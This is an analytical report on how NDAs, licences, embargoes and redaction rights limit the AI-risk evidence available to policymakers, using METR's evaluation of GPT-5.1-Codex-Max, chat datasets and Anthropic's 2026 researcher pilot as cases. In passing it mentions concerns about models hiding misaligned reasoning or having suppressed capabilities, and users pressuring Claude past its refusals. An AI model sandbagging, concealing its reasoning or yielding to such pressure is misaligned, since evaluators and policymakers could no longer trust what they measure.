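# How access and licensing terms affect which AI risk evidence reaches policymakers

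## Who holds evidence about AI risk and how it reaches policymakers

Evidence about AI risk covers what AI systems can do, how people use them, and what goes wrong. Governments draw on all three kinds when they write rules for AI, set up testing bodies or decide to leave a practice unregulated. Much of this evidence originates inside the companies that build the systems, and people outside get it under access terms, which are contractual, legal or technical conditions on who may see, use or publish a piece of evidence. Examples include the licence on a downloadable dataset and the confidentiality agreement that an outside tester signs before working with an unreleased model.

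Companies have real reasons for such terms. Users share private information with chatbots, a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker, and competitors would like to know which industries buy a rival's product. But the same terms can keep a regulator from learning about a danger that a company's staff can see.

### The three kinds of evidence

Capability evidence comes from tests that count how many tasks, such as repairing faulty software, a model completes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can run these tests on versions nobody else has. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park. Outsiders can study a released model through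 an ordinary account, but they need the developer's consent to study an unreleased one.

Usage data are records of what people ask AI systems to do and how the systems respond. Who has them depends on who runs the computers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes several arrangements. OpenAI develops and hosts ChatGPT's models and provides the application, so it has the whole record. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it, so the traffic passes through Microsoft's servers. If people download a model and run it on their own machines, nobody has the usage data at scale.

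Some findings can come only from the company that holds the user conversations. For its safety document *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI used de-identified conversations with an earlier model to estimate, before release, how often the new one would behave unsafely. An outside researcher could write test questions but could not know how closely they resembled what people ask.

Victims, journalists and security researchers see the harm from an AI incident, while the company has the logs of what the model did. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people seeking evidence from them, including the model, internal documentation and logs. It treats logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice, and says that access to the model or its data does not settle that question. Civil society groups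 keep public incident databases, but Stein and colleagues point out that these draw on public channels.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics, nonprofits and other third parties cover bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than developers' own reports do. But only developers can speak with authority on the origin of training data, the labour behind content moderation, and costs.

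### One finding from test to official report

Tracing one result shows where access and licensing terms apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. METR ran the model on a set of software tasks, most of which human contractors had completed while being timed, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon about 30 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.

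METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement. It studied the model's reasoning traces (the working notes a model writes before it answers) and received confidential information from OpenAI. If a developer refuses any such arrangement, outsiders cannot run this kind of test and are limited to what the public product and its terms of service allow.

METR's conclusion that the model posed low risk also depended on assurances from OpenAI. The company stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these statements and noted that it had not independently verified them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve METR's text, a right that allows a company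 to delay a publication, cut material from it or block it.

Outside researchers could check only part of the work. METR had described its method in a separate paper, which others can criticise, and anyone with the same tasks could repeat the runs on the released model. They could not check the assurances, because the non-disclosure agreement keeps the details confidential. METR then published the work on its website. An embargo, a period in which chosen parties know a finding but nobody publishes it, causes delay at this stage.

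The measurements then entered official documents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They cite METR's method paper, not its Codex-Max evaluation, and their more detailed figures (just over two hours at a 50% success rate, 25 minutes at 80%) are closer to METR's numbers for GPT-5, so exactly how the measurements reached them can only be inferred. Whichever model it describes, the half-hour claim omits most of the measurement's context. "Reliably" means an 80% success rate, and METR's confidence interval for Codex-Max ran from 9 to 80 minutes.

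Five months later, the executive summary of the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) said that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Four and seven months are the doubling times of the two trends against which METR compares its results. These cuts were made in summarizing, and no contract required them. The non-disclosure agreement matters because METR's figure for Codex-Max is sound only if OpenAI told METR about everything that would raise it substantially, and a legislator who reads the figure cannot check whether OpenAI did.

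### The main restrictions

The table lists the terms that recur in AI evidence. A dataset licence, which comes in several forms, determines whether others may copy, analyse, redistribute or sell a dataset. Examples that name nobody are illustrations.

| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Lets anyone copy, analyse and republish, usually with credit to the source | A ministry downloads a public collection of chats, recounts it and prints the result |
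| Non-commercial licence | Allows reuse except for business purposes | A university may analyse the data, but a consultancy that a ministry pays may not |
| No-derivatives licence | Allows people to share unchanged copies only | A statistics office may pass on a dataset but may not publish a corrected version |
| Commercial licence | Grants use for a fee, often with limits on passing the data on | A research group buys web-traffic figures and may publish only its own totals |
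| Terms of service | Bind anyone who uses a company's model, and may limit research on it | A company closes the account of a researcher who probes its safeguards |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Obliges a person to keep secret what they learn | METR worked under one when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Redaction right | Lets a company remove material from an outside report before publication | A developer strikes out a passage on its training methods |
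| Embargo | Lets chosen parties know a finding before anyone publishes it | A tester warns software makers of a flaw and publishes a month later |
| Statutory confidentiality | Keeps information given to a regulator from the public by law | An agency receives an incident report that it may not release |

Even reports for policymakers come with licensing terms. Bengio and colleagues' report carries the UK's Open Government Licence, which permits reuse, including commercial reuse. The United Nations reserves all rights in its panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) and requires written permission for commercial reproduction. An academic journal's entry for the same report carries a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and altered versions. Anyone can read all of these, so the restrictions affect people who want to translate, adapt or sell the material.

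### Four effects on policymakers

An access term can leave a policymaker in one of four positions, and they call for different remedies.

Some evidence may remain unseen outside the company that holds it, most clearly when it concerns models the company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs to know such a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but cannot compel the company to disclose that information until it has shown that the law applies. Better publication rules for outside evaluators would not help, since no outsider knows what to ask for.

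Evidence can also arrive late. If task horizons double every four to seven months, a figure that was right in February is too low by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 in July. Access terms cause only part of such delay, because official reports also go through long rounds of drafting and review that a faster release by the company would not shorten.

Policymakers often see only a summary of the evidence. METR's readers get a summary of OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI's safety document gives rates of unsafe behaviour without the conversations behind them. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but without them a reader who defines "unsafe" differently cannot recalculate the rates.

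Finally, a policymaker may be able to read the evidence in full but not reuse it. Under a licence that forbids altered versions, an official can read a dataset, but their agency cannot publish a merged or corrected version. This is the mildest of the four effects for a single reader, but it matters more to governments that rely on contractors or need the material in another language.

### How much companies disclose

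Two recent surveys give a general picture of public disclosure. The first is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance for companies that provide foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications run. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how far 13 providers had progressed since 2025. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the providers include Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Pratt and Tanjaya divided four disclosure practices into 19 processes.

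Partnership on AI found that the leading companies made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field made limited progress on reporting incidents. The summary page rates the rest of the field's progress on sharing usage information "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. Overall, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report the child sexual abuse material they find, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

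That gap limits what anyone can conclude from incident counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium of AI statistics, records a rise in documented incidents. Use of AI has also grown very fast. Without knowing how many interactions there were per incident, a reader cannot tell whether the systems are becoming more dangerous or only more widely used. The companies that host the models hold those interaction counts.

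The second survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether the company had disclosed a particular item. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly serve businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, share no information about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks.

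The fall from 58 to 41 somewhat overstates the change in conduct, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. Scores also partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and they scored considerably higher than the others. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

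Wan and colleagues rank usage data and impact among the most opaque topics. This seems to contradict Partnership on AI, but the two surveys differ enough that both can be right. Partnership on AI measured progress and rated the leaders separately, whereas Wan and colleagues' index records what each company has disclosed about its flagship model. Only nine companies appear in both surveys, and the index is about five months older. Neither measures access terms as such. Stefaan Verhulst, writing for Data Stewards (2026), makes a similar complaint about the AI Index and proposes that future editions track whether independent researchers can access data and which legal barriers stop them.

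### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. A government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but people may be harmed while it waits for firm evidence. The UN panel describes the same dilemma and adds that it might be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

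Whether policymakers should wait for more evidence depends a good deal on why it is missing. Some of it does not exist yet. Nobody knows whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, or how far AI raises the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic, and the UN panel lists both among its evidence gaps. More research may help here, and a government has at least some reason to delay rules that would be hard to undo. Companies already hold other evidence that policymakers lack. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because even if the scientific gaps were closed, developers would still know things about their training data, safety problems and internal test results that policymakers do not.

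The case for waiting for that sort of evidence looks weak. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. The interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest that companies give disclosure low priority unless it helps sell a product or a regulation requires it. A government that will not regulate without company evidence therefore lets those companies decide when it can act.

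Several groups want governments to require evidence before deciding on restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of where AI researchers agree, asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models that companies use only in-house. Stein and colleagues would start with figures such as the volume of use by industry and region. They warn that voluntary requests favour whichever companies have good relations with the government, and point to the UK's statistics office, which can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

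Disclosure duties also have drawbacks. Usage figures broken down by industry can show competitors where the gaps in a market are. The proposal on internal deployments acknowledges that openness about AI-driven research could intensify the race between developers, though it describes this risk as minimal. An agency also has to know enough to ask for the right data, and the UN panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

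It also matters who receives the information. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, and argues that this cannot build the trust that public disclosure can. Stein and colleagues report that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety in other industries where governments promised full confidentiality. However, a company may refuse to hand over details that an attacker could use unless the report is confidential. Such a report eases the dilemma only for the agency that receives it, since legislators, independent researchers and other governments get no new evidence.

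## Chat records: open collections and company usage reports

People outside the AI companies can learn how chatbots are used from a few open collections of conversations or from the statistics that companies publish about their own users. Readers can inspect every chat in the open collections, but most of the usable collections date from 2023 and 2024 and come from unusually technical people. The company statistics cover hundreds of millions of users, but outsiders can't check them. Legislators who rely on different sources can form quite different ideas of what people want from AI.

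### The open collections

In 2023 a group of mostly university researchers published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a free website where people could try AI models. Visitors chatted with one model or compared two models' answers to the same question. They needed no account, and by accepting the site's terms of use they let the researchers release their chats. The accompanying paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), counts 210,479 users by internet address between April and August of that year, and describes most of them as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest systems. Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that most of the public would have encountered at the time, account for fewer than 15,000.

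WildChat is closer to ordinary ChatGPT use. AI2, a nonprofit research institute, collected it through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, were free to people who agreed to share their chats. The first full release covers April 2023 to April 2024 and holds about a million conversations, more than half in languages other than English. AI2 warns that the site mainly attracted developers and others in the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal details people type into chatbots, makes a similar point about sensitive and disallowed requests.

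A newer edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but people were apparently running scripts on the free chatbots that supplied its conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that 39% of the conversations open with a template, defined as the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, 6% of the whole collection, sets up a persona called Zexy for a gaming chat group. Most of the templated traffic arrives in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson discarded everything from September 2024 onwards, which leaves only data more than two years old.

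Researchers use these freely available collections as a baseline when newer data are closed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but warns that it does not represent ChatGPT's users. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 WildChat conversations to study how AI systems fail people without anyone noticing, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used LMSYS chats that were over three years old when it appeared. Old data do more harm to studies of AI failures than to studies of how people treat AI, because a failure rate for GPT-3.5 describes a system that companies have long since replaced, whereas people's rudeness to chatbots may have changed less.

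The licences are not why the data are out of date. Zheng and colleagues considered releasing new data every quarter, but said they would need sponsors, computing power and enough visitors. It has also become harder to persuade people to share their chats in return for free model access. Free access to GPT-4 was attractive in 2023, but companies now give away better models themselves.

### What the licences allow

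The LMSYS licence permits research and commercial use. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), which reproduces its main terms, users must apply safety filters and may not try to identify anyone or pass the data to third parties. AI2 first released WildChat under one of its own ImpACT licences, but *WildFeedback* (2024) already lists it under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), an open licence. AI2 also moved Dolma, a large collection of text for training models, to a more open licence. AI2's *Making a switch* explains that researchers had found uses for Dolma that AI2 had not expected, and mentions their feedback.

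The difference affects work that builds on both collections. *ExpGuard* (2026), a dataset for content filters, drew 5,345 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,680 from WildChat. It republishes the WildChat prompts but gives instructions for fetching the LMSYS ones from the original provider. Anyone can still check the work after accepting a second set of terms and rebuilding part of the sample, which for a ministry would be more a nuisance than an obstacle.

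There is a case for the stricter terms. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that automated filters removed personal details from WildChat before release, but researchers later found more and alerted the creators, who took steps to remove them. The paper also questions how many users had read the agreement they accepted. Other people may have downloaded the earlier version before it was corrected, and an open licence lets them republish it. A ban on transfers means that everyone gets the data from one source, so corrections can reach them. Some researchers choose not to share raw chats even when the licence allows it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used both collections but did not redistribute raw chats from either.

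The details that make the data useful can also expose people. WildChat includes each user's country, state and scrambled internet address. *WildFeedback* notes that such identifiers could let researchers link conversations from the same person. Hicke and Tomlinson did this for a harmless purpose, to see whether people's habits change.

### What the companies publish

The main source on ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's Economic Research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. It follows the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression were both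 relatively small. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but a Harvard summary gives about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. The two figures probably refer to different samples within the study.

No one on the research team saw a user's message. Software stripped out identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. This protected users far better than WildChat did, but it also prevented the researchers from reading the chats to check whether the categories fitted. According to Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of such studies, OpenAI validated its classifiers on WildChat. The catalogue lists the replication materials as partial.

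Hicke and Tomlinson had access to the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but they also used WildChat, labelling 300 of its conversations by hand to test a classifier that judged whether the AI had completed the user's task. They agreed with each other on only 62% of the labels, and the conversations the classifier judged incomplete were largely ones in which the user had no task and had typed something like "Hi". Open chats therefore help companies and their partners show that their measurements work, but an error rate found among WildChat's technical users may not hold for everyone else.

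The OpenAI study also excludes business and education accounts, users under 18 and anyone who was not logged in, and it infers gender from names, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The study is of little help to a legislator concerned with children's use of chatbots or with AI in offices.

OpenAI's staff had a large part in choosing the questions. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, notes that the OpenAI co-authors gave the project privileged access to data, and praises their care over privacy. The company's announcement links the results to its belief that access to AI should be a basic right. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders could not use the same logs to study less welcome questions, such as how often ChatGPT's medical advice is mistaken.

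Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index, on the use of its model Claude. It sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and has found that use is heavily concentrated in rich countries. The March 2026 edition compares newer users with people who signed up earlier. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, criticizes both companies' reports because the companies set the categories and release only summary statistics that nobody can re-analyse. However, both companies have published the instructions they give their classifiers, so outsiders can use them to classify chats they find elsewhere.

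### Chats that users hand over

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. Each participant downloaded their full chat history with OpenAI's export feature, and a script on their own computer removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. The dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each participant's self-reported age and gender. It is far more recent than the open collections, and the researchers could read the chats.

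The sample is also skewed. Two thirds of the participants are men, many are students, and all do paid work online. In India, 18.5% of conversations concern work, compared with the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues report worldwide. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the gap to their younger participants, and they do not present their figures as national estimates.

The study's most useful result for policymakers may come from using software to group similar chats instead of relying on OpenAI's categories. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in Brazil and India, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria. OpenAI's categories put much of this under general headings such as practical guidance.

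### Three uses in five records

The table compares the sources on coding, creative writing and emotional support. The WildChat and Copilot percentages are for people who used the service on ten days or fewer.

| Record | Dates | Coding | Creative writing | Emotional support or self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | April–August 2023 | The majority of questions | One of several smaller uses | Not a separate topic |
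| WildChat-4.8M (Hicke and Tomlinson) | March 2023–August 2024 | 14.5% | 21.6% | Not a separate topic |
| Bing Copilot (Hicke and Tomlinson) | April–September 2024 | 5.1% | 3.5% | Not a separate topic |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's logs (Chatterji and colleagues) | To July 2025 | Relatively small | Part of writing, a top-three topic | Relatively small |
| ChatGPT, donated chats (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | December 2022–February 2026 | 7.6% in India, the highest of four countries | A leading personal use in Nigeria | About a fifth by the end |

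A legislator who knew only LMSYS-Chat-1M would think chatbots were tools for programmers and might worry first about insecure code. In WildChat, fiction looks even more important than code, so copyright might seem the first concern. In the first ten days of the Copilot study, 62.4% of tasks were simple factual lookups, like those people do with a search engine, so the accuracy of answers would seem the pressing issue. OpenAI's study suggests that people use ChatGPT for everyday advice and help with writing, which gives little reason to put emotional use high on the agenda, while the donated chats suggest that it belongs there.

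*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 26.7% of the ChatGPT users surveyed had used it for mental health support. This is compatible with mental health making up a small share of messages, because the survey counted people. If 100 people each send ten messages and 27 of them each send one about their mental health, the topic makes up 2.7% of messages but concerns 27% of users. The share of users is more useful for planning a helpline, while the share of messages is more useful for estimating computing costs.

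### Why the shares differ

The gap in coding and creative writing comes mostly from who the users were and which product they used. Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same classifier on WildChat and Copilot conversations from overlapping periods and still found coding nearly three times as common in WildChat, and creative writing six times as common. Some of this difference comes from the product rather than the users, because Copilot was attached to a search engine and the study covered only its English interface. Users also differed within Copilot. Those active on 26 days or more devoted 8.9% of their conversations to programming, compared with 5.1% for occasional users. WildChat's mix of subjects is closest to that of these heavy users, though even they did far less creative writing. The two open collections also differ. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, found a cluster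 of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that creative writing was more common in WildChat.

The effect of a chat collection's age is easiest to isolate when the users, the product and the categories stay the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or requesting a task, rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of the users. Across the whole sample, this share was a few percent at the start, so someone reading chats from 2023 could reasonably have thought self-expression was a minor use. Writing and technical help dominated the early period, but by 2025 guidance and information seeking had replaced them as the main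 uses. This suggests that an old collection will also tend to overstate how common coding is now.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed over the six months of the study, and that the shifts in the overall figures came from newcomers with different habits. The two studies seem to contradict each other, but both may be right because they measured different behaviour over different lengths of time. The source of the shifts matters little to someone with an old dataset, because requests to generate text still rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of Copilot tasks within the six months.

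Much of the disagreement about emotional support comes from differing definitions. Hicke and Tomlinson's thirty subjects include mental well-being under health and medicine, which doesn't separate it from questions about physical health. OpenAI's small figure for self-expression measures a topic, while the "fifth" in the donated chats measures a way of talking that can occur with any topic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also changed OpenAI's definition of this way of talking. OpenAI counts anything that is neither a question nor a task, but they count only the sharing of emotions, statements or reflections.

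One of them then read 400 of these expressive conversations, 100 from each country. Purely emotional ones were rare. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal details made it specific. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another had paid an online seller who then stopped replying. It would therefore be a mistake to report that a fifth of ChatGPT conversations in these countries are emotional support. Reading the conversations also showed that a chatbot's medical answers shouldn't be tested only on short, impersonal questions, which no one could have learned from a table of topics.

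### Estimating self-harm from outside

Rare but serious uses are even harder to measure from open data. Suppose a legislator wants to know how many people talk to ChatGPT about harming themselves. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 863 of the million conversations for self-harm, about one in 1,160. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 gives about 600,000 people a week.

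That number should not go into a speech, because it is a share of conversations presented as a share of people. The flag covers text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, so it can catch a short story or a hobbyist's attempt to get past a model's safeguards. It applies to both the user's words and the model's replies. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that the software had missed. These errors push the number in opposite directions, and the open data give no way to tell which is larger.

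OpenAI is much better placed, because it can connect chats to accounts. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), it ran automated classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of its voice mode and of a random comparison group. It also surveyed users through a pop-up and matched the heavy users' answers with their chats, which no human read. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella summarize the findings as showing that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of people but has measurable consequences for well-being. An average over all messages would largely hide such a group. Outsiders cannot find it, or run a different classifier over the same conversations to see whom OpenAI's classifiers missed.

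Privacy is a good reason to withhold the chat logs. In the privacy survey, 47.0% of respondents had asked ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 35.3% had discussed their personal finances, despite expressing reservations about chatbot privacy. Few of them would want a stranger to read their chats to check OpenAI's figures. But secure access to the logs, in which a researcher submits a method and receives only totals, would address much of this objection.

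### What company research leaves out

If only companies can study their logs, their choice of topics matters a good deal. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on pre-release work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, including persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial settings.

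Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial incentives. A company that documents harm from its own product may lose customers and give evidence to people suing it. But universities don't sell chatbots, and only 6% of their papers dealt with the same matters, which complicates this explanation. Strauss and colleagues would answer that academics lack the data. That seems plausible as a partial explanation, but the paper counts do not distinguish a lack of data from a lack of interest.

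The 4% figure has limits because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and excluded system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, which report some of this testing. A count of publications also can't show whether a company never studied a question or studied it and didn't publish the results. They also note that Clio, the tool Anthropic uses to summarize conversations, covered people who use its app but not businesses that build Claude into their own products. They propose structured access to companies' operating records, probably with some legal protection for companies, because the records could expose them to liability.

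### Proposals from 2024 and what followed

A year earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, had set out ways to open up usage data. Nicholas (2024) wrote in *Grounding AI Policy* that AI companies then offered outsiders no information about how people used their products. He proposed that users donate their chats, that companies publish statistics on sensitive areas such as health and education, and that researchers get direct access to logs under technical safeguards.

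Researchers have made real progress in collecting donated chat histories. Nicholas expected donation to raise few privacy concerns but to attract unrepresentative volunteers, and the Clickworker study supports both predictions. OpenAI's export feature made that study possible, and other researchers have collected ChatGPT histories in Europe by relying on people's legal right to their own data. But recruiting is slow, and the four-country study has 1,252 participants, too few to learn much about rare harms.

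Companies now publish usage statistics too, but these differ somewhat from what Nicholas asked for. He wanted experts in high-risk fields to help decide what the reports should contain, and he warned that companies could use such reports to serve their own interests. OpenAI's list of 24 topics puts health, fitness, beauty and self-care in one category, so a health ministry cannot tell from it how many people ask about medical symptoms and how many ask about beauty products.

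Direct access to chat logs has progressed least and raises the hardest objections. It could expose users' private information, and a competitor could use a model's answers to build a cheap imitation. Logs also do not always reveal a user's intent. A request for an email demanding an unpaid sum, for example, could come from a fraudster or from someone who is owed money. Nicholas suggested secure "clean rooms" for analysis and rules that would let companies test such schemes without legal risk. In practice, researchers have often gained access by working with the company. Hicke did the Copilot study during an internship at Microsoft Research, under rules that allowed only aggregates over more than 200 users. Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers and the European Union's data-access laws offer other routes.

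One of Nicholas's examples shows what a legislator would gain from knowing how people use chatbots. In 2024, soon after a study found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about American elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions worldwide. That may have protected voters from errors, or it may have cut them off from a source they were using well. To judge which, a legislator would need to know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they asked, but Google holds those records.

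## Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers on usage data

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups put their own questions to a large sample of recent conversations with Claude. The groups received percentages and short descriptions but never saw a conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as an attempt to give outsiders both real usage data and a choice of questions.

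### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR as partners. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company wanted expertise it lacked, and it already had relationships with all three.

The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group wrote a list of questions to ask of every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic's staff helped word the questions so that the software could run them, and the groups tested them on WildChat, the open collection of chats. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions.

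Anthropic then ran the questions through Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers every question about it. The tool counts the answers to questions with fixed choices and groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, which Claude names and describes. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A researcher who asks what guidance people want might receive a cluster called "help with tax returns" and its share of the sample, but none of the conversations in it.

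Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on the Claude.ai website, and METR received results from about 250,000 in Claude Code, a programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026 on consumer plans, so the pilot left out companies' accounts and the products that businesses build on Claude. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It also spanned the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

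Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing it on. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send in a first draft.

| Group | Subject | Open-ended clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% | Full paper |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 3.85% | Preliminary |
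| METR | How much time Claude Code saves | 1.8% | 2.96% | Preliminary |

### What the contract allowed

The agreements let Anthropic review the groups' work for users' privacy, information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies, Anthropic's confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic had no other say over the content, and the groups may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. METR had worse terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text.

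Two of the four grounds could be interpreted broadly. A review for accuracy might become a dispute over conclusions, though Anthropic reports that the corrections it requested concerned how the drafts described its tool. Confidentiality can also cover a lot of material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes separate work inside the company in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

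Anthropic's strongest control was over which data the groups received. Its Societal Impacts team made the final decision, though the groups could say what they liked about that data. Anthropic says it passed on most evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people had got around Claude's safeguards. It also told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. Withholding those descriptions seems sensible for most purposes, since policymakers usually need to know what people attempted more than how they got around the safeguards. But it would be a poor choice for a study of how well the safeguards work, which would lose the clusters it needed.

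Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a different account of the removals in the Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, for breaking its usage policies. If so, the remaining data should contain little misuse. Anthropic's account fits the results somewhat better, because the paper still reports a cluster of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals. Anyone hoping to estimate misuse from these data would first need to establish which account is correct.

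### What Stanford found

Shao and colleagues are the only group to have published in full. Oxford and METR were still writing their studies in August, and neither appears to have released its study by early December 2026.

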